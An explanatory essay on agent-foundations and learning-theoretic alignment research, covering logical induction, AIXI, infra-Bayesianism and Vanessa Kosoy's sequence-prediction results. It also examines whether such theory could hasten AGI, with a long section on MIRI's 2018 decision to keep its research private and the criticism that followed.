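# Whether agent-foundations and learning-theory alignment results could accelerate AGI

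## What are agent foundations and learning-theoretic alignment research?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Its researchers look for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, learn and choose. In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, defined an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This definition covers humans and possible aliens as well as machines. Kosoy's programme within the field, the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), bases its theory of agents on statistical and computational learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computing time a learner needs.

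A theory of how agents learn and plan might also help engineers build better agents. That could lead sooner to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some alignment researchers have withheld or delayed results for this reason.

### Why anyone wants a theory of agents

Much of the field developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on AI risk around 2000 and decided in 2018 to keep most of its new findings private. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its early technical programme. The paper describes a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby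 computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can find plans its programmers never imagined, and that its makers also need to know exactly what problem it solves and why it should be expected to solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model for such knowledge. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can use it to understand what their practical methods should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want the same for general intelligence. They concede that in many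 fields the application came before the theory, but argue that this order is unacceptable where mistakes could kill people.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) argues that experiments on today's systems reveal little about larger ones with different designs unless a theory connects the two. With a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions and then concentrate on checking the assumptions, as cryptographers do. (A secure protocol still fails if someone uses an easily guessed password.) Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* adds that humanity may not get a second attempt at building the first very powerful system, so researchers may be unable to build a prototype and fix its flaws as they usually would. Progress in this research is also hard to judge. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, and one reader asked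 how anybody would know in the meantime whether the work was making progress.

### Logical induction

A result from MIRI illustrates what this research produces. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about facts, such as how a coin landed, but not uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who has not done the calculation should give it a probability of about 10%.

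*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time) makes unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the algorithm kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for successive digits of pi, a trader who sold every share would gain an average of about 5 cents per share, without end. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. The same condition implies many other good properties, including well-calibrated probabilities and accurate beliefs about the algorithm's own beliefs.

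The algorithm can in principle run on a computer, but very inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It forms beliefs but does not choose actions.

### AIXI and its gaps

The learning-theoretic agenda begins with the problem of choosing actions. Its starting point is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that repeatedly acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning those that some computer program could simulate. Simpler environments start with more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its initial weight is roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. AIXI updates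 these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments with those weights. Another agent may still do better in any single environment.

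Kosoy's agenda starts from the problems with this picture. The first is that AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no program can carry out the calculation. Hutter proposed a version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but its computing time grows as t·2^l. For programs of 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, 2^l is already around 10^90.

AIXI also has no performance guarantee for any particular environment, including ours. Its prior depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language chosen. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a bad choice of language can make AIXI nearly certain from the start that any departure from some arbitrary course of action will bring zero reward forever. As long as that course yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets the evidence that would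 correct the belief.

Learning theorists would instead like a regret bound, a proved limit on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its environment. For example, it might be proved that a learner facing two slot machines with unknown odds loses, on average, at most 2√T coins over T plays compared with always playing the better machine. Over 10,000 plays that is 200 coins, or 0.02 per play, and the limit per play shrinks as T grows. AIXI can have no such bound over all computable environments, because some contain traps, which are mistakes that can't be undone. If action A leads to permanent ruin in one environment and action B does in another, no learner can safely find out which environment it is in. Kosoy sees this as a fault in the usual definition of a guarantee more than in the agent.

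The gap that has most visibly shaped her agenda is nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. For example, a learner may assume that a coin has a fixed bias when the flips in fact follow a pattern. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that if heads and tails strictly alternate, such a learner settles on a chance of one half, which is wrong but usable. But if the flips come as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each run, the learner gives a chance of about two thirds to the side that just came up, right before the other side's longest run yet.

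According to Kosoy, real agents are always in this position. An agent can only work with hypotheses it has the computing power to use, while the world contains the agent's own hardware and other agents at least as complicated. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends. Even AIXI has this problem, because a world containing a second AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends the theory to allow for other universal agents. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart without being able to compute either, and gave a working example from graph theory. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis class that people could write down and a machine could learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

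Kosoy lists three further problems with AIXI. Its goals depend only on its own observations, whereas a person can care about how many people have malaria without seeing them. It measures simplicity from its own viewpoint, which is like judging a law of physics by how easily it predicts the colours one person sees. It also describes an ideal agent without helping anyone recognise the imperfect agents that exist.

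### Infra-Bayesianism

The usual response to nonrealizability is to guarantee only that a learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on some fixed list. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside the simplest kinds of learning. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces the ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, with a hypothesis that is a set of distributions. The agent maximises its worst-case expected utility over the set.

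A hypothesis can then be true while leaving most of the world unspecified. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes repeats Kosoy's example of an endless string of bits. The hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is zero" corresponds to the set of all distributions in which that holds. If the odd-numbered bits are all zero, the hypothesis is correct whatever rule the even-numbered bits follow, even one that no computer could reproduce.

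Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected payoff of at least 0.4, and a bet that pays 1 on tails has an expected payoff of at least 0.3. The agent values each bet at this minimum, so it takes the heads bet over a sure 0.35 but not over a sure 0.45. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would value the heads bet at 0.55 and choose it over the sure 0.45. Splitting a stake equally between heads and tails pays exactly 0.5 however the coin lands, so the infra-Bayesian agent values the split above both individual bets, which an agent that simply averages would never do.

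This caution helps against an opponent who can predict the agent. Gelb describes a questioner, Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them, and a player who bets on the answer wins 1.1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with the player's answers expects to gain 0.05, and so bets. But Omega knows how the player would answer both questions, and asks one the player would get wrong if there is one. The player therefore wins only if both answers are right, which has a one in four chance, and loses 0.475 a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent declines to bet if its hypothesis leaves open how Omega chooses the question, because every bet then has a negative worst case.

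The agent can still learn by holding many such hypotheses and using evidence to find out which is right. In the version that Kosoy and Pathak study, regret compares the learner with someone who knows the right hypothesis but not what will happen within it. If the coin's chance of heads stays between 0.6 and 0.7, and that narrower range is one of the agent's hypotheses, a learner with low regret must in time earn at least about 0.6 a round from bets on heads. Kosoy and Pathak give a fast algorithm for one case of this version.

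*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) tests worst-case reasoning in agents that choose repeatedly between two options. In risky worlds, the higher-reward option carried a chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that began 99% sure of safety had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs. Worst-case reasoning did worse when 99% of worlds were safe, with a median regret of 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian one. These are toy problems, but they suggest that the method helps most when an agent's starting beliefs are badly wrong.

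### Alignment, capabilities, or both

In AI research, a system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what its makers want. A new result may help people align a system without changing its capabilities. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, pose the problem of finding preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but neither causes nor prevents the press. Another result may only make systems more capable, such as a training method that reaches the same performance with half the data. Some results would do both. A way to learn people's preferences from fewer examples would help a system serve its users' real aims and make it better at almost any job they gave it.

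Results that advance both AI safety and AI capabilities are dual-use. When safety research makes AI more capable or brings AGI forward as a side effect, people in the field call this a capabilities externality.

Soares and Fallenstein tried to choose their problems with this in mind, looking for tools for designing aligned systems "in particular" rather than intelligent systems in general. For instance, they suspected that existing methods of reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently were already good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, though perhaps not one that acted well. Kosoy has a broader goal, a general theory of intelligent agents. She holds that any fundamental question about agency matters for alignment, because an AI with important features nobody understands is unlikely to be aligned.

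## Why did MIRI keep most of its research private from 2018?

In November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute would stop publishing most of its research. Under the new policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares feared that the research might help other people build more capable AI. He also gave reasons for the policy that would apply even if the research posed no danger.

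### What MIRI was working on

The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including the technical details of several projects begun in 2017. The most ambitious aim of these projects was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train almost all of today's neural networks. In gradient descent, a program measures a network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. The method works for a huge range of tasks, but people can hardly understand the inner workings of the networks it produces. MIRI wanted a method that would apply just as broadly and produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start.

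In other projects, researchers looked for parts of thinking that they could make fully transparent, or used software to experiment with alignment problems. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his undisclosed work as a mix of mathematics and implementation.

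MIRI also continued its older work on embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. It still published some of this work, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists a large update to its introduction to the subject. But most of the research outside the 2017 projects was also nondisclosed by default.

A finished alternative to gradient descent that was equally general would have been a new way to build powerful AI, even if it was safer. MIRI had no such method in 2018. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon. In the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's link post for the announcement, *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Charlie Steiner doubted that an alternative could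 be much easier to understand, since any model that recognises cats has to be very complicated. A leak at that stage would have done little direct harm, but other people might have developed the ideas into something dangerous over the following years.

### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the product of this research deconfusion, which Soares explains as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. At ten, he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed, and he was no longer confused, although he was no better a mathematician than those of 1700. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and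 James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few equations that anyone could learn.

Soares valued logical induction for the same reason. He cared less about the algorithm itself than about the fact that, a few years earlier, nobody could write down even an impractical way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

He thinks people's current ideas of "optimization" and of "aiming" an AI at a task are too vague for anyone to direct a very powerful system safely, but he doesn't think people need better ideas to build one. Evolution, which involves no understanding, produced human intelligence by selecting only for reproductive success, and humans then used that intelligence to invent birth control. On this view, deconfusion is necessary for making AGI safe but not for building it. That is some reason to expect deconfusion to help safety more than capabilities,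 though it could still help people who would have reached AGI anyway get there sooner.

MIRI's staff had worried about such shortcuts before. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that they "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. They had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict.

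### The argument from capabilities

Soares starts with the case in which MIRI succeeds, because he expects most of its impact to come from that case. Success would mean a clear theory of how to build systems that people can align, which other AI researchers could learn. He then asks whether such a theory would also make AI more powerful.

Alignment theory might resemble interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it might return the range from 1.974 to 2.025, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up so that the true answer can't fall outside. Inventing this took careful thought, and it gives a guarantee that ordinary arithmetic lacks, but it doesn't speed up any calculation. If alignment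 theory is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible.

But a theory of alignment might instead resemble probability theory. Nobody can build an image classifier from probability theory alone, and a programmer can build one while hardly thinking about the theory. Yet probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. A theory of alignment that played a similar role could lead other people to new capabilities, and Soares thinks it is much less clear that MIRI would do good by spreading such a theory.

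He argues that it is very hard to tell in advance which of these a given insight will resemble, because the harm would come from ideas that build on it, perhaps five or ten years later. He therefore favours delaying publication, in some cases for a very long time. Since nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it, delay would also let MIRI decide later whom to tell. It could share one finding with the public and another only with safety groups that keep secrets well.

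This is a reasonable case for caution, but it holds only if waiting reveals what an insight will lead to. Mathematicians founded probability theory in the seventeenth century, and one who waited to learn its effect on computing would have waited about three hundred years. A small group working in private will also usually explore an idea's consequences more slowly than a whole field. Soares himself says that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that somebody else will waste effort rediscovering it. He calls the harmful case "quite plausible" but gives no further estimate of its probability, and he says that he is describing his own thinking rather than offering an argument that should persuade everyone.

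He also concedes that the worry matters less if deep learning is already close to AGI, because a new theory would have little time to change how people build it. MIRI's research would then matter mostly through its direct contributions to the safety of deep learning. Many at MIRI thought this scenario plausible in 2018, but they disagreed about it, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

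### How much depends on the capability worry

Soares expected secrecy to speed up the research. Researchers who knew that an insight might advance capabilities tended to "flinch away" from having it until they had thought through the consequences, which they seldom had time to do. When MIRI held closed retreats, or set aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and general agreement, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Soares suspected that most of the deep ideas MIRI wanted lay in the area researchers had been avoiding. His evidence consists of researchers' own reports, including his, with no comparison of their output with and without secrecy.

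Explaining work to outsiders also takes time, and he thought few would benefit. He compared MIRI's current findings to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had turned them into equations. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the research. He added that privacy might help people concentrate, as some startup founders report, but gave this little weight.

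These reasons support less secrecy than MIRI adopted. Letting researchers think without worrying is a reason to share ideas with colleagues first and judge their safety later. That reason would apply even if every fear proved unfounded, but it doesn't justify withholding a result that MIRI has already judged safe. The effort of writing is a reason not to polish papers, but it doesn't stop anyone from posting rough notes. Only the worry that a result could advance AI capabilities could justify keeping finished, useful work private for years. The other reasons could justify only delaying publication or publishing less.

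The timing of the policy also suggests that the worry was not the only reason for it. Soares says that MIRI had held off in earlier years because of the policy's drawbacks. By 2018 the institute was less short of money and public attention than it had been, so those drawbacks mattered less. He reports no new discovery that had made the research look more dangerous.

### Costs and early criticism

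MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, and MIRI would no longer speed up the work of people elsewhere by sharing insights as they arose. Visitors and distant colleagues could offer less useful feedback. Donors would have less evidence for judging the institute, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment and did not worry much about slowing outsiders down, but it expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full.

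Readers on LessWrong were fairly sympathetic to the policy. Ben Pace thought it very bad for building a field of alignment research but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own progress. David Manheim saw the same problem in biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so could give attackers ideas. He agreed that having to separate what you think from what you may say is a real burden.

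Donald Hobson said that MIRI had overlooked future recruits. If AGI was far off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were still students, and a student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work. He suggested that MIRI post material, even in rough form, once it was confident the material was safe, because dedicated readers would still use it. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout expected to be frustrated if his dissertation duplicated insights MIRI already had, though he thought the policy might still be worthwhile.

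Another commenter, rk, asked whether researchers could keep only some kinds of work private. Someone who believed that AGI might require deep new insights could withhold work on the nature of intelligence and publish methods that would help align systems like today's but could not help build a new kind of agent. This would preserve much of the benefit of publishing if researchers could tell the two kinds of work apart, but Soares thought they often could not.

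### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, was a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described how secrecy affected her there. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops with MIRI.) She left before Soares announced the policy, so her account concerns the practices that led up to it.

Taylor recalls that around early 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and that the institute then became very secretive. This seems to conflict with Soares's concession that the danger shrinks as AGI approaches. The two are compatible if MIRI's leaders expected AGI in, say, fifteen years, because an insight would still have had time to spread and produce results. If they expected it in five years, the concession would have removed much of the case for secrecy.

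According to Taylor, researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to speak to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. Colleagues also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, saying that open discussion of the subject would bring AGI closer.

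Some readers replied that military and intelligence organisations routinely restrict information this way, even among trusted colleagues, to limit the damage from mistakes. Taylor answered that researchers could have admitted to having a secret project without describing it, which would have revealed almost nothing of technical value and left everyone else free to talk. This is a serious objection for a research group, because conversation between colleagues is one of the main ways it makes progress.

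In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that MIRI put secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research. For example, it kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments private without specifying most of the harm it feared. She also thought the secrecy made MIRI's claims impossible to check. MIRI asked a great deal of employees and donors because of its potential impact, but withheld the information they would have needed to judge that impact or whether the secrecy was justified. Secret knowledge can sometimes be checked. Mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, for example, kept their methods private and proved that they had them by winning public contests.

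Taylor recalls a conversation in which Soares told her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, and encouraged her to work out herself how they fit together because explaining it would be dangerous. Soares disputes this, saying that he did not think it likely that the pieces were available and did not believe that he or Taylor could produce a working design.

Soares replied to the first post that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He was more critical of the second, writing in its comments that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Taylor acknowledged there that not everyone remembered the rule about asking colleagues, though she recalled hearing it at a meeting and objecting to it. She also believes that the secrecy contributed to a severe mental health crisis,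 but other commenters disputed its causes. Her account is good evidence that secrecy could burden a researcher heavily, but weaker evidence of exactly what MIRI required or how its other researchers fared.

### What became of the private research

In December 2019 MIRI reported that the 2017 projects were progressing steadily but that it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects and others turned to new experiments.

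The secrecy may have contributed to this failure. MIRI had expected it to speed up the research, which turned out to be too slow. But MIRI did not name secrecy as a cause, and a search for a replacement for gradient descent would plausibly have failed in public too. Taylor has said that MIRI produced far fewer good publications after 2017 and that she doubts its private research was as good as its earlier public work, but she acknowledges that disillusionment may have biased her judgement.

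The predicted harm to MIRI's fundraising was small in the short run. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, mostly from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and decided that it did not need a winter fundraiser. It also kept publishing some research, and picked out two pieces as the most interesting of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world, and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism.

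The failure makes it less likely that publication in 2018 would have brought AGI much closer, since the people who understood the ideas best could not make them work. But a larger field might have succeeded where a small institute did not, or found some other use for the ideas. Because MIRI has not released the results, outsiders can't check this or learn from the failure, and another group may spend years on an approach that MIRI has already tried. There is also no example of a withheld finding that later proved dangerous, which would have been the clearest evidence for the policy.

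In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without a halt to the development of more powerful AI. MIRI still feared spreading capability insights. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement under which governments would restrict some research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs, since better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power. The restrictions MIRI adopted in 2018 had applied only to its own research.

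## Could Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory lead to more capable AI?

Vanessa Kosoy is research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). MIRI helped fund her research for years, but she publishes her theorems and algorithms. None of her published algorithms is close to a competitive AI system. The finished theory might still lead to more capable AI, because it would include a way to learn efficiently about almost anything.

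### Three routes from theory to practice

In her 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy named three ways people might use a theory of agents. They might combine it with a theory of deep learning to prove things about systems built from neural networks. They might invent new algorithms outside deep learning that people understand well. Or they might design practical methods by analogy with simpler ones that come with proofs.

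Each route could also make AI more capable. Engineers found many deep learning techniques by trial and error, and Kosoy points out that nobody has a good theory of why they work. A theory that let researchers prove what a network had learned would have to explain how networks learn from data, and engineers could use that explanation to choose better designs.

The link to more capable AI is even clearer if the theory produces a new kind of algorithm. Kosoy wants aligned AI that can defend people against dangerous AI. Defending people this way would require a superhuman ability to model the world and make long-term plans. Anyone who obtained the algorithm could try to give it other goals.

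Her example of the third route is Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. It keeps a table that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Suppose the table values an action at 5. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the best action is valued at 8. If the agent counts future reward at 90%, the first action now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the agent raises its estimate from 5 part of the way towards 8.2. Mathematicians have proved that, under suitable conditions, these estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

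No table could hold an entry for every possible screen of a video game. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind replaced the table in Q-learning with a neural network, and their system learned to play Atari games from the pixels. This was an advance in capabilities, but the convergence proof for the table does not cover the network. Kosoy hopes that provably aligned toy algorithms could guide practical designs, as tabular Q-learning guided deep Q-learning. A company could likewise use her theory to build a more capable system that lacks the alignment guarantee.

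### The search for a learnable prior

The part of the agenda closest to practice is the search for what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives its hypotheses at the start. No computer can use AIXI's prior, and the priors that computers can use efficiently cover only worlds much simpler than ours. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets the goal of finding a prior that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough to describe the real world, but still lets an agent learn and find good actions in reasonable (polynomial) time.

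This is hard because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of objects. A world of 100 objects, each in one of ten states, has 10^100 possible states, and no agent can learn about them one at a time. People cope by thinking of the world as made of parts. Kosoy wants a formal language that can describe many kinds of such structure without ever producing a description that is too hard to compute with.

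An agent with such a prior would learn quickly in unfamiliar environments, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, already learn in roughly this way. In that case, the theory would mostly explain an ability that AI already has, though the explanation might help engineers improve it. Publishing the theory would be riskier if transformers don't learn this way, because it could then give AI an ability it lacks.

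Kosoy gives the theory of deep learning a low priority because many academics already work on it and because breakthroughs "might have major capability implications". She says other parts of her agenda may also have such implications. She advises alignment researchers to work on deep learning theory only if they have the discipline to censor themselves when necessary.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a scenario in which her kind of theory would matter a great deal. A system might come close to human level by imitating people, because a human mind is much simpler than the whole world, but still be unable to learn directly about a world too complex for it to model. AI progress would then stall until somebody found the missing ideas, after which superhuman AI might follow quickly. Kosoy's agenda treats learning in such a world as one of its main problems, so a published solution could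 end the stall. However, developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, so AI no longer depends on imitation alone and may never stall in this way.

### Predicting repetitive sequences

In March 2026 Kosoy published *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026), which she regards as the first major progress towards such a prior. The paper studies programs that predict each symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. It uses ideas from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols. Kosoy aims to prove that a fast program makes few mistakes on any sequence with a certain kind of short description.

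One such description is a straight-line program, a list of rules that produces exactly one string. Take the string 01 repeated until it has 1,048,576 symbols. The first rule produces "01", the second repeats the output of the first twice, the third repeats the output of the second twice, and so on. The string is complete after 19 doublings, so 20 rules describe more than a million symbols. Kosoy measures a program's size by counting the items on the right-hand side of its rules. Each rule here has two, so the size is 40.

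Her main algorithm, Lempel-Ziv Plurality (LZP), divides the sequence into pieces instead of looking for these rules directly. It does this with LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that is also used in ZIP files. Each piece is either a symbol that has not appeared before or the longest possible copy of something earlier. The number of pieces is never larger than the size of the smallest straight-line program. LZP predicts the next symbol by finding every earlier occurrence of the current piece and choosing the symbol that most often followed it.

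The example string has only three pieces: 0, 1, and the rest, which copies the string from two places back. LZP may get the first three symbols wrong because it has nothing to base a prediction on, but it makes no mistakes from the fourth symbol on.

In general, if a sequence of n symbols has m pieces, LZP makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes. For the example, this gives 3 × (1 + 20) = 63. The proof treats each earlier occurrence as a candidate for the source of the current piece. Each time LZP makes a mistake, it discards the candidates that pointed to a wrong symbol, which are at least half of those remaining. With about a million candidates, this can happen at most 20 times before only the true source is left. The first symbol of the piece may add one more mistake.

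LZP is also fast on highly repetitive sequences. It stores the list of pieces instead of the whole history and predicts without unpacking the list. If the number of pieces grows only as a power of log n, the total running time is almost proportional to the length of the sequence. Earlier predictors used a related compression method, LZ78, which can't reduce n symbols to fewer than roughly √n pieces. In the example, that would be about 1,000 pieces instead of three.

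A simpler algorithm in the paper, Hierarchical Dictionary Plurality, handles sequences in which a small machine can work out any symbol from the digits of its position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110..., a symbol is 1 if its position, counting from zero and written in binary, contains an odd number of ones. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two ones, so the symbol is 0. A machine with two states can track whether the count so far is odd or even. For a machine with m states that reads positions in base k, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times k·m·log(m+1)·(log n)². Unlike LZP, this algorithm needs someone to choose the base, and most real data has no obvious one.

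However, LZP's guarantee is informative only for a narrow range of sequences. For a sequence of about a million symbols, it limits the number of mistakes only if the pieces average more than 21 symbols. A million coin flips would give around 50,000 pieces, and the bound on mistakes would then exceed the number of symbols. When a reader asked how well LZP predicts text, Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it, and that she expects any remotely decent text predictor to need a theory of random sequences. She called the present setting a toy model. LZP also doesn't choose actions.

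Two sequels show how difficult the method is to extend. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) adds patterns in which symbols at regular intervals, such as every third symbol, copy earlier ones. The algorithm for the broadest class of patterns runs in polynomial time and makes at most a constant times m·log n mistakes, where m is now the size of the smallest description of this new kind. But Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an algorithm that is very fast and uses little memory, but it covers fewer patterns. A frugal universal prior would need both efficiency and breadth, and Kosoy leaves open whether the trade-off between them is avoidable.

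### What Kosoy expects from these results

When Kosoy announced the first paper on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, she described three possible uses. The most modest was a toy model of an agent that is more realistic than AIXI. The second was an explanation of why deep learning generalises so well, which she thinks experiments could test. The most ambitious was "a practical way of building AI that bypasses deep learning altogether". She saw no barrier in principle to extending the results, and had leads on how to do so for random sequences and reward-seeking agents.

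Kosoy did not discuss in the post whether this could help people build dangerous AI, although the question applies to the second and third uses. The second belongs to the theory of deep learning, which she had given low priority partly because it could advance AI capabilities. The third resembles MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent, which MIRI kept private.

The makers of an AI that learns a person's goals from data need some guarantee that it will learn the right ones, and a guarantee that only applies to impossibly slow algorithms is of little use. Kosoy therefore seeks efficient learners before solving the rest of alignment. At present the new results offer more to safety than to capabilities. Kosoy notes that deep learning is already efficient and predicts text extremely well, but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes. Her algorithms come with proofs, but only for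 sequences far simpler than text, so a developer who only wants good predictions has no reason to switch. That would change if someone extended the method to noisy data and matched the performance of neural networks.

### Two papers from 2025

Kosoy's other recent work is further from a usable system. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study infra-Bayesian agents, which plan for the worst case their hypotheses allow. Their examples have commercial value: a robot that works around people, a self-driving car, and a system that manages investments while other traders try to exploit it.

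The paper extends an existing measure of how hard it is to learn to act well, the decision-estimation coefficient. An action can give an agent a good reward now or information about which hypothesis is right, and the coefficient is large when no action gives it enough of either. Appel and Kosoy use their version to prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine whether an agent learning a given set of hypotheses can reduce its average loss at a reasonable rate.

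For an agent that plays T episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, regret provably grows no faster than about H√(S³AT). The earlier limit was about H²·∛(SAT²). If the number of episodes quadruples, the new limit doubles, while the old one grows by a factor of 2.5. But the new limit gets worse much faster as the number of states grows. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes lower than the old one only after about 400 million episodes. The algorithm that achieves the new limit is also not computationally efficient, and it is unknown whether a fast one could do as well.

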